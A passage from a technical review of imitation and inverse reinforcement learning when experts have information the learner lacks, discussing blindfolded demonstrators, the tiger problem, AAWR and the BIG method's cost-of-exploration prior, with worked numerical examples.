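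The second measure multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs. For object goals, that average is 0.66 for imitation and 0.41 for reward learning, so the imitator took more direct routes when it succeeded. This would fit an agent that walks straight to objects it can already see and rarely finds the others, but Weihs and colleagues did not publish success rates by starting distance.

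The two tasks differ in much more than whether the agent knows where to go. They use different simulators and homes. For object goals, the agent can also tilt its camera, and it succeeds only if it stops within a metre of the object with the object in view. The imitation methods differ too, since the student controlled its own training runs in the point-goal task, while the object-goal task used DAgger. It is also unclear how much training each task used, because the paper's text gives 50 million steps for point goals and 100 million for object goals, but its table of settings reverses these figures. A cleaner experiment would use one set of homes and tell half of the agents where the object is.

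The point-goal result also shows that imitation can work well even when the expert has much more information than the student. The planner knows where every wall is, while the student has only a camera and the direction of the goal. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting imitation gap significant, yet the student succeeded almost as often as an agent trained on reward, and took shorter routes. Presumably the goal's direction and the camera view are usually enough to choose the next step.

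### Demonstrators who cannot see the answer

If extra information stops an expert from searching, withholding it should bring the searching back.

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with human demonstrators. In one experiment, people played two video games, a maze and a heist in which the player collects keys to open coloured locks. Some players saw the whole level from above, while the "blindfolded" players saw only the area immediately around their character. Each group supplied 4,000 successful runs on 200 levels. In the maze, the sighted players averaged 28.6 steps and the blindfolded players 51.6.

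Zisselman and colleagues then trained one imitator on each group's runs. Both imitators had a memory, and both saw the whole level, because the blindfold applied only to the people. They did about equally well on the levels used for training. On new levels, the imitator of the blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the other's score declined slightly.

The blindfolded players' runs are longer, so they also contain more training examples. To check whether this explained the difference, Zisselman and colleagues trained another imitator on 4,600 runs by sighted maze players and compared it with one trained on 2,000 blindfolded runs. The two sets matched in total steps, but the sighted players' imitator still did poorly on new levels.

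In the second experiment, people steered a robot arm to push a peg into a hole of the same shape. They saw the scene through cameras on the arm, and software masked the hole for the blindfolded group. On one of the five training shapes, masking the hole raised the average demonstration length from 68.8 steps to 194.4. Policies that imitated the blindfolded group did better on every shape, whether they trained on two shapes or five, and the advantage was larger with two.

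The researchers also replaced the mask with random noise of different strengths, using 400 demonstrations at each strength. The imitators trained on the square and the star.

| What obscured the demonstrators' view | Successful demonstrations | Imitator on the square and star | Imitator on the new plus and ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 71%, 67% | 20%, 17% |
| Noise, strength 100 | 96% | 100%, 88% | 96%, 79% |
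| Noise, strength 170 | 95% | 92%, 71% | 58%, 62% |
| Noise, strength 200 | 58% | 46%, 38% | 21%, 54% |
| Mask over the hole | 100% | 96%, 96% | 100%, 96% |

A moderate amount of noise raised success on the plus from 20% to 96%. Stronger noise made the demonstrators cover a wider range of positions but helped their imitators less, and at the highest strength the demonstrators often failed too. Zisselman and colleagues warn that each task may need a different blindfold, because people don't explore if it hides too little and can end up moving almost at random if it hides too much.

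These imitators generalised better, but the experiments don't directly test the averaging result. The imitators could see the hole, so the sighted demonstrators had no information about it that the imitators lacked. With only two training shapes, the imitator probably never learned to read the orientation of an unfamiliar hole from its image, so it could not use the information it received. The blindfolded demonstrators' search did not depend on the shape, so it also worked on new shapes. A direct test would cover the hole in the imitator's images as well. The success rates also don't show how much the imitators explored, and the measures of exploration (the length of the runs and the variety of positions visited) describe only the demonstrations.

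Zisselman and colleagues support the result with an upper limit on how far the imitator falls short of the best policy for each task. One term in this limit is proportional to

√(I/m),

where m is the number of tasks demonstrated and I is the mutual information between the task and whatever the demonstrator bases their actions on. Reducing I to a quarter lowers this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the demonstrator choose worse actions. It can be zero if the task rewards only eventual success and the blindfolded demonstrator still succeeds. Where every step costs something, the searching that the imitator copies has a price, and an imitator that can see the hole might pay this price without needing to.

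### When copying an informed expert still wins

Song and colleagues compared imitation with reward learning on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged walker run, a dog walk, and a humanoid walk. The expert received the full state of the simulation. The student received the last three camera images, which usually reveal most of that state without the student having to act to gather information.

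Without random disturbances, DAgger achieved the highest return on all three tasks. It also took less computing time than reward learning, even counting the time to train the expert. Behaviour cloning from recordings was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid. Song and colleagues ran each experiment five times and published the returns as curves.

Reward learning overtook DAgger as more random noise was added to the motors. Giving the student more images sometimes helped reward learning but did not help DAgger.

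Their theory gives a reason. Suppose each image identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ and may mislead otherwise. If the body moves predictably, a few good images are enough to work out where it will be later, so an occasional bad one does little harm. The student's loss is then at most a constant times δ, regardless of episode length, plus a term for the student's limited memory. Each additional image in memory multiplies the bound on the memory term by √(8δ), or about 0.09 for δ = 0.001.

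If the motion is random, old images go out of date. In the extreme case, the state changes completely at every step and only the current image helps the student. With δ = 0.01, the student might misread an average of one state in every 100 steps, and no amount of memory would prevent this. Song and colleagues prove that in such a task no student can reproduce the expert's behaviour closely over a long episode. A student trained by reward learning can instead choose whatever action does best given the uncertainty, as the agent that walks round the lake does.

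Song and colleagues also compared experts that had the same information but used it differently. They trained five experts, all of which saw the full state, with motor noise ranging from 0.1 to 0.5, and had students imitate them in an environment with noise of 0.2. Students did better imitating some of the experts trained with more noise than imitating the one trained at 0.2. The difference was large for the humanoid and small for the dog.

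To explain this, Song and colleagues measure how unpredictable the expert's action is to the student:

E[1 − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) πᴱ(a | s)].

This *action-prediction error* is zero if the expert takes the same action in every state that the student considers possible. An expert used to being knocked off course tends to act similarly in similar states, so confusing two of these states matters less. Experts with lower estimated error produced better students. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no motor noise, probably because the images then revealed almost everything.

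These results agree with the averaging proof, in which extra information matters only where it changes the expert's actions. But none of these three tasks requires the agent to act to obtain information, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees need some assumption that excludes tasks that do.

Imitation also beat reward learning in a task where Weihs and colleagues had three agents spread out to cover three landmarks while avoiding collisions. The experts saw everything, but the students saw only what was within a limited distance. The imitators finished with an average reward of −416.7, compared with −456.0 for reward learning and −405.6 for ADVISOR.

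### Extra information used to judge actions

Extra information need not reach the student through an expert's actions. In Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, robots use additional sensors during training only to judge how good an action was. The method, asymmetric advantage weighted regression (AAWR), starts from demonstrations, which may be poor, and can continue with the robot's own attempts. It trains the policy π to maximise

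E[exp(A(s, z, a)/β) · log π(a | z)],

where z is what the robot observes and remembers, and s is the hidden state or the extra sensor readings. The *advantage*, A, is how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. The policy imitates all the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. The setting β controls how strongly the weights differ.

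In one simulated task, a robot arm had to use a camera on its wrist to find an object, then pick it up. The expert knew where the object was and went straight to it, although the robot's camera could not always see it. A policy trained to imitate this expert learned quickly at first but levelled off at 80% success. It learned to approach the centre of the workspace, which failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view. AAWR learned to scan the workspace and reached 100%. Hu and colleagues averaged each method's results over ten training runs.

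This comparison changes several things at once, because AAWR learns from reward and also uses the extra information differently. For a narrower comparison, Hu and colleagues trained AAWR with and without the extra sensors, along with behaviour cloning, on the same demonstrations for four search tasks with a real robot arm. The extra information was the location and outline of the target in the camera image. Each policy had to find a toy among shelves or cabinets, after which π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, took over to grasp it. The search score is higher when the robot brings the toy into view, approaches it and keeps the camera on it. The second figure in each cell is the percentage of trials in which the robot then grasped the toy.

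| Search | AAWR | Same method without extra sensors | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, first toy | 92.4; 44.4% | 79.6; 0% | 29.9; 20.0% |
| Bookshelf, second toy | 81.3; 44.4% | 62.6; 16.7% | 47.7; 16.7% |
| Bookshelf and cabinet | 78.2; 40.0% | 52.3; 10.0% | 28.1; 15.0% |
| Cabinet and two sets of shelves | 73.2; 50.0% | 33.2; 40.0% | 31.5; 15.0% |

Here, extra information during training made the robot search better in all four cases. The policy received the same observations in both versions, so the difference came from judging the recorded actions more accurately. A hand-written program that checked every hiding place scored higher on search in two of the tasks, but took 105 to 297 steps, compared with 27 to 46 for AAWR.

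Behaviour cloning did badly even in the last search, where 94% of the demonstrations had succeeded. The experiment did not vary what the demonstrators knew, so this result doesn't show that their extra information caused the failure. The set contained only about 50 demonstrations, and copying errors alone could account for much of the failure.

In another task on a real robot, a different arm had to pick up an object using only its joint readings and the object's initial position. The evaluator also received an estimate of the object's current position. After a short period of practice on the robot, AAWR picked up the object in 89% of trials, compared with 55% for the same method without the extra information and 41% for behaviour cloning. When the object slipped, the AAWR policy tried again at the original location, unlike the imitators trained without examples of failed guesses.

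An informed evaluator can still give too much credit to a lucky guess. In the tiger problem, suppose the current policy is equally likely to listen, open the left door or open the right door, and always opens the safe door after listening. Its average return is −27. An evaluator that knows where the tiger is assigns an advantage of 36 to listening, 37 to opening the safe door and −73 to opening the other door. With β = 20, the updated policy listens 49% of the time, up from 33%. With β = 1, it listens only 27% of the time, because the exponential gives a lucky guess almost three times the weight of listening. The same kind of hindsight caused A2D's error in the one-move maze.

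### Checking and hedging in language models

When a language model learns from a copy of itself that sees the answer, the closest equivalent to looking is checking its work or considering another approach. Robert and Qader (2026) review the evidence from mathematical reasoning in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. They report that Kaur and colleagues found less backtracking, fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", and fewer points at which the reasoning could change direction when the teacher knew the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms in models trained to reason at length, although the same information helped models trained mainly to follow instructions. In the same review, Kim and colleagues found that students of over-informed teachers expressed less uncertainty and did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Such words are an indirect measure of checking, since a model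 can write "wait" without reconsidering anything, but the loss of accuracy suggests that some useful checking disappeared too. The amount of information also mattered. A full worked solution gave the best results when the model had little room to reason, but did harm when it had more. The models had to solve all these problems alone, so the results provide no evidence on whether they also stop asking people for missing facts.

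## Whether inferring the expert's goals avoids the problem

An imitator copies what the expert does without learning what the expert is trying to achieve. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the learner tries to infer that goal by searching for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes this as asking why an expert behaves as it does instead of how. The learner then plans for the inferred reward using its own information.

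Inferring the expert's goals could lead the learner to gather information again. In the tiger problem, a learner that inferred the true rewards would calculate that listening first earns 9 and guessing loses 45 on average, so it would listen. The fruit-picking robot could infer that its human pickers want ripe fruit and decide to turn a fruit around on the branch when it is unsure whether the fruit is ripe.

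The learner also needs to know how its own actions work, including how accurate its hearing is. It can learn this in a simulator, even one that gives no rewards.

### When the learner ignores what the expert knew

Most IRL methods allow for the expert making some mistakes. A common model is the noisy expert described earlier, who takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). A higher *temperature* α (earlier written τ) means more mistakes. The learner chooses the rewards that make the recorded actions most probable.

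Suppose the learner assumes that the expert sees only two closed doors, as the learner does. The expert opens each door half the time, so the learner infers that the expert values the two doors equally. If the doors are equally good, finding out what is behind them is worthless, so the learner opens one at random, as the averaged policy does.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, 25% of the total, and treatment B to the others. The doctors know each patient's blood pressure, but the dataset omits it. Standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors' decisions are mistakes. With α = 1, the inferred advantage of B is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. A planner using this reward would give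 everyone B and gain nothing by measuring blood pressure.

No one can tell from the dataset alone whether the doctors were careless or well informed. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are experts and ask how much missing information would make the doctors' choices look optimal. They first fit one reward function to all the episodes. They then hold that function fixed and adjust the reward separately for each episode, using the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions predictable enough.

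In the medical example, suppose the analyst wants every recorded choice to have a probability of at least 95%. At the temperature Benac and colleagues use, 0.3, a patient who received A needs an adjustment of about 1.2 and one who received B needs about 0.55. Doubling the temperature would double both figures, so adjustments can be compared only at a fixed temperature. Benac and colleagues report that, in tests that included simulated navigation, a cancer simulator and intensive-care records, the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information and separated episodes by their hidden context. An engineer can therefore use the method to tell when the expert probably knew something more, but it does not recover the missing facts.

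Records of what happened after the expert's choices can also reveal the mistake. If they include what was behind each door the expert opened, they show gold every time. An expert who was guessing would have a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of finding gold in all of a thousand runs.

A learner that models the expert as better informed can judge each action by what the expert believed at the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier method that checks whether an agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs. The informed expert knows the true state, so it opens the left door when the gold is on the left and the right door when the gold is on the right. From this, the learner infers that the expert prefers gold to the tiger.

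Vuorio and colleagues tested this correction in a small loop of states, where the expert earns 2 at one state and then returns to the start. One route to the reward passes through a state with a penalty of 1. The other avoids the penalty, but whether it is open depends on a hidden setting with two possible values, one of which held in 90% of episodes. A learner that ignored the setting assigned similar rewards to the two routes, and its policy didn't take the better one even when it was open. A learner that took the setting into account learned a policy as good as one trained on the true rewards. The researchers gave this learner the correct probabilities for the setting, so the experiment did not test how well a learner could infer them.

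### The same demonstrations, different stakes

Even with a correct model of what the expert knew, the learner can't tell how much looking is worth. Let g be the reward for finding the gold, t the reward for meeting the tiger and c the price of listening, and suppose that hearing is perfect. The expert opens the safe door at once whenever g > t and c > 0. At even odds, perfect information is worth half the difference between the two payoffs, so an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is should listen first when

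(g − t)/2 > c.

The demonstrations show that both sides of this inequality are positive. They don't show which is larger. Here are two reward functions that produce exactly the same expert behaviour:

| | Original rewards | Mild tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the gold | 10 | 10 |
| Meeting the tiger | −100 | 9 |
| Listening | −1 | −1 |
| Expert's choice | Open the safe door at once | Open the safe door at once |
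| Average return from guessing | −45 | 9.5 |
| Return from listening first | 9 | 9 |
| Learner's best plan | Listen | Guess |

More demonstrations can't help the learner tell the two reward functions apart. An expert that never errs would produce any given set of recordings with the same probability under either reward function. By Bayes' rule, a learner that initially considered them equally likely would still do so after a million recordings.

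*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explains that IRL is ambiguous in general, because even exact knowledge of the expert's policy leaves a *feasible set* of equally plausible reward functions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the learner's choices. The ambiguity matters here because the ratio of (g − t) to c determines whether the learner should listen, and that ratio can take almost any value within the feasible set.

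*Advances in Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, 2024) describes a robot moving among steep ledges. The expert knows where the ledges are and stays well away from them. A robot without this knowledge may need to move slowly and turn around when it detects a ledge. The expert's route shows that falling is bad, but not how much delay the robot should accept to make a fall less likely.

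### What an expert's mistakes could reveal

An expert that sometimes errs can reveal how much reward its mistakes lose, if it makes the worse mistakes less often. Under the original rewards, the noisy expert with α = 1 listens first in 27% of runs and almost never opens the tiger's door. From the ratio of 27 to 73 between listening and opening the safe door, the learner can infer that listening loses about 1. If the expert opens no wrong door in 1,000 runs, the tiger is at least 5.5 worse than the gold, with 95% confidence. Guessing between the doors would then lose at least half of 5.5 on average, which is well above 1, so the learner can conclude that it should listen.

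With the mild tiger, the same expert would listen first in 21% of runs and open the tiger's door in another 21%. The learner would conclude that the two mistakes are equally bad and that guessing is better than listening.

This inference works only if the expert makes mistakes, and makes worse ones less often. If the expert's hand slips equally often whatever the consequences, the learner can't tell how bad a mistake is from how often it happens. Some experts, such as a route planner, make no mistakes at all. If the learner sees no mistakes in 1,000 runs, it finds only that g − t and c are both above some minimum, which doesn't determine their ratio.

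The learner's assumed temperature can then determine the size of the inferred rewards. Vuorio and colleagues point out that as α approaches zero, arbitrarily small differences in reward explain the expert's choices. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 choices between gold and tiger, all for gold. For these same recordings, a simplified calculation with the prior strength that Vuorio and colleagues set for the tiger task gives a most probable difference between the two rewards of 0.14 at α = 0.01, the value they used, and 9.9 at α = 1.

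### Adding a prior on exploration

Vuorio and colleagues accept that the demonstrations can't supply the missing quantity, so their method, BIG (Bayesian solution to the imitation gap), asks the engineer to supply it. The method gives the learner recordings of experts who knew the hidden state and a simulator that shows the effects of actions. The learner never sees a reward, during training or afterwards.

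The first stage infers rewards from the demonstrations. BIG assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = ν(s, a)ᵀω, where ν lists the features and ω their weights. The tiger task has one feature for each state, so the weights are the rewards of the states. The learner starts with a bell-shaped prior over ω and updates it using the exponential model of the expert, judging each action given that episode's hidden state.

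To avoid solving a new planning problem for every candidate ω, BIG estimates *successor features*, the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after a given action. Multiplying them by ω gives the action's value. Training raises the weights of features that the expert reaches more often than the model predicts and lowers the weights of those reached less often, while the prior pulls all the weights towards their starting values.

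In the second stage, the engineer supplies information that the demonstrations leave out. The engineer chooses a lowest and a highest reward, r_min and r_max, and BIG rescales the inferred rewards to that range. The engineer also lists the states where exploring is allowed. In the tiger task, these are the two states in which the agent has just heard something. BIG replaces the inferred rewards for these states with k · r_max, where k has its own prior. Vuorio calls this the *cost of exploration* prior. It describes how undesirable it is to visit a state that the expert never visits, compared with staying where the expert goes.

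Without this replacement, IRL may equally penalize all the states that the expert never visits. The expert avoids both the tiger and the listening states, so the learner may penalize hearing a useful sound as much as meeting the tiger.

In the third stage, the learner plans for the combined rewards while keeping a belief about the hidden state. It doesn't need a demonstration of looking, because it can calculate that a look would improve its later choices. BIG itself plans exactly under both the belief and the prior, but the experiments approximate the best policy with a neural network.

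Only the mean of the prior on k affects the plan, because the agent maximises its average return and never observes a reward from which it could learn more about k. A prior spread evenly between −0.2 and 0 therefore leads to the same behaviour as certainty that k is −0.1.

### The experiments

In the tiger experiment, hearing was 85% accurate, and Vuorio and colleagues set the reward limits at −100 and 10. They varied the mean of k and trained ten agents for each value. Agents with a higher mean listened more often and found the gold more often, up to a limit. When the mean was 1, so that listening was as rewarding as finding the gold, the agents never opened a door. Plain IRL, without the prior on k, did not produce the desired search behavior. The paper reports the success rates only in a chart.

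The second test used a two-door maze, which the agent saw as an overhead image. The agent could listen in any cell, and listening revealed which door led to the gold. After it opened a door, the agent spent one step with the gold or the tiger and then returned to a nearby cell for another round. The expert always took the shortest path to the gold.

With k = 0.01, BIG's agent performed about as well as one trained on a reward function the researchers wrote by hand. With the inferred rewards alone, the agent began by choosing a door at random. A middle range of k values worked similarly well, so the engineer doesn't need to know k exactly, but values outside that range made the agent listen too much or too little. Vuorio and colleagues trained eight agents per setting and again published the returns as charts.

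Both experiments gave the learner the correct rule for inferring the hidden state from its observations. They also gave it a prior specifying which states were worth exploring, an assumption that Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge may be too strong in harder tasks. The main comparison was with IRL without this prior, because most other methods for this problem need access to the true reward.

### How much of the looking comes from the prior

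The single-choice tiger problem makes it possible to calculate what the prior contributes. Keep the demonstrations, the 85% hearing and the limits of −100 and 10, and change only the mean of k. The best plans, without discounting, again wait for a lead of a certain size:

| Mean of k | Reward for each sound | Lead required | Average number of sounds | Chance of opening the safe door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
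| −5 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −2 | −20 | 1 | 1 | 85% |
| −0.5 | −5 | 2 | 2.7 | 97.0% |
| −0.1 | −1 | 3 | 4.2 | 99.5% |
| −0.02 | −0.2 | 4 | 5.7 | 99.9% |

The true value of k is −0.1. An engineer who chose −5 would get an agent that guesses, and nothing in the demonstrations would show that the choice was wrong. If k were above zero, the agent would earn a reward for each sound and, in this version of the task, would listen forever.

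The reward limits matter in the same way. If the engineer correctly sets the penalty for each sound at 1 but chooses −10 instead of −100 as the lowest reward, the agent stops listening at a lead of two. With a lowest reward of −1,000, it waits for a lead of four. Vuorio and colleagues call their limits arbitrary, although they say that the limits reflect how undesirable it is to fail. In the maze, they set the limits at −0.05 and 1. The expert goes straight to the gold in both tasks, yet meeting the tiger could be ten times as bad as finding the gold was good in the first task, and at most one twentieth as bad in the maze.

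The engineer still has to make the decision when using a vague prior. Suppose the engineer considers all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely for the gold and the tiger, as long as the gold's reward is higher. The average rewards are then 1/3 and −1/3, so perfect information is worth 1/3 on average. If the penalty for listening is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it averages 0.5, which is more than the information is worth, so the agent guesses. With a range of 0 to 0.5, the average penalty is only 0.25 and the agent listens.

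The demonstrations still identify the gold as the goal, and in the maze they help the agent learn which places are worth reaching. An engineer using BIG therefore doesn't have to write a complete reward function. But the engineer does have to specify where the agent can look, the penalty for looking and how bad failure is, and these determine whether it looks. Vuorio and colleagues say the problem would be unsolvable without prior information about the penalty for exploring.

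### Other sources for the stakes

An engineer can state a requirement instead of setting a penalty. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) adds rules about the task to IRL for learners with partial information. The rules use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. For example, a rule might require a vehicle to reach a target and return without leaving the road. The engineer also chooses the minimum probability with which the learner must satisfy the rule.

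Their basic method looks for a policy whose expected reward features match the expert's. In the tiger problem, no policy available to the learner can match these features exactly, because the expert finds the gold every time without listening. Even a learner with perfect hearing has to listen to find the gold every time, and if it never listens, it finds the gold only half the time. Djeumou and colleagues note that even a learner that knew the reward might have to behave differently from a fully informed expert.

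A rule can determine which part of the expert's behaviour to keep. Suppose the learner must avoid the tiger with a probability of at least 99%. If it hears correctly 85% of the time, stopping at a lead of two gives only 97%, so it has to keep listening until the lead is three. In experiments by Djeumou and colleagues, such rules improved the learned policies, especially when demonstrations were scarce. However, the engineer still has to supply the 99% threshold, just as they supply k.

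A learner can also infer the stakes from demonstrators who lack the information themselves. Suppose a demonstrator who hears correctly 85% of the time always waits for a lead of three before opening a door. If the demonstrator is choosing optimally, the penalty for opening the wrong door must be between about 63 and 326 times the penalty for listening once. The true figure is 110. A learner could therefore infer from these recordings that listening is worthwhile, which it couldn't do from any number of recordings of the informed expert.

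Meher and colleagues varied the information given to the demonstrator in their object-search task, although their robots imitated actions instead of inferring rewards. One planner was given the location of every target, and the other searched room by room without that information. They trained a student on each planner's demonstrations, using the same architecture and training settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of the demonstrations. The room-by-room planner has to weigh the effort of entering a room against the chance of finding something there, and its student can learn from those choices.
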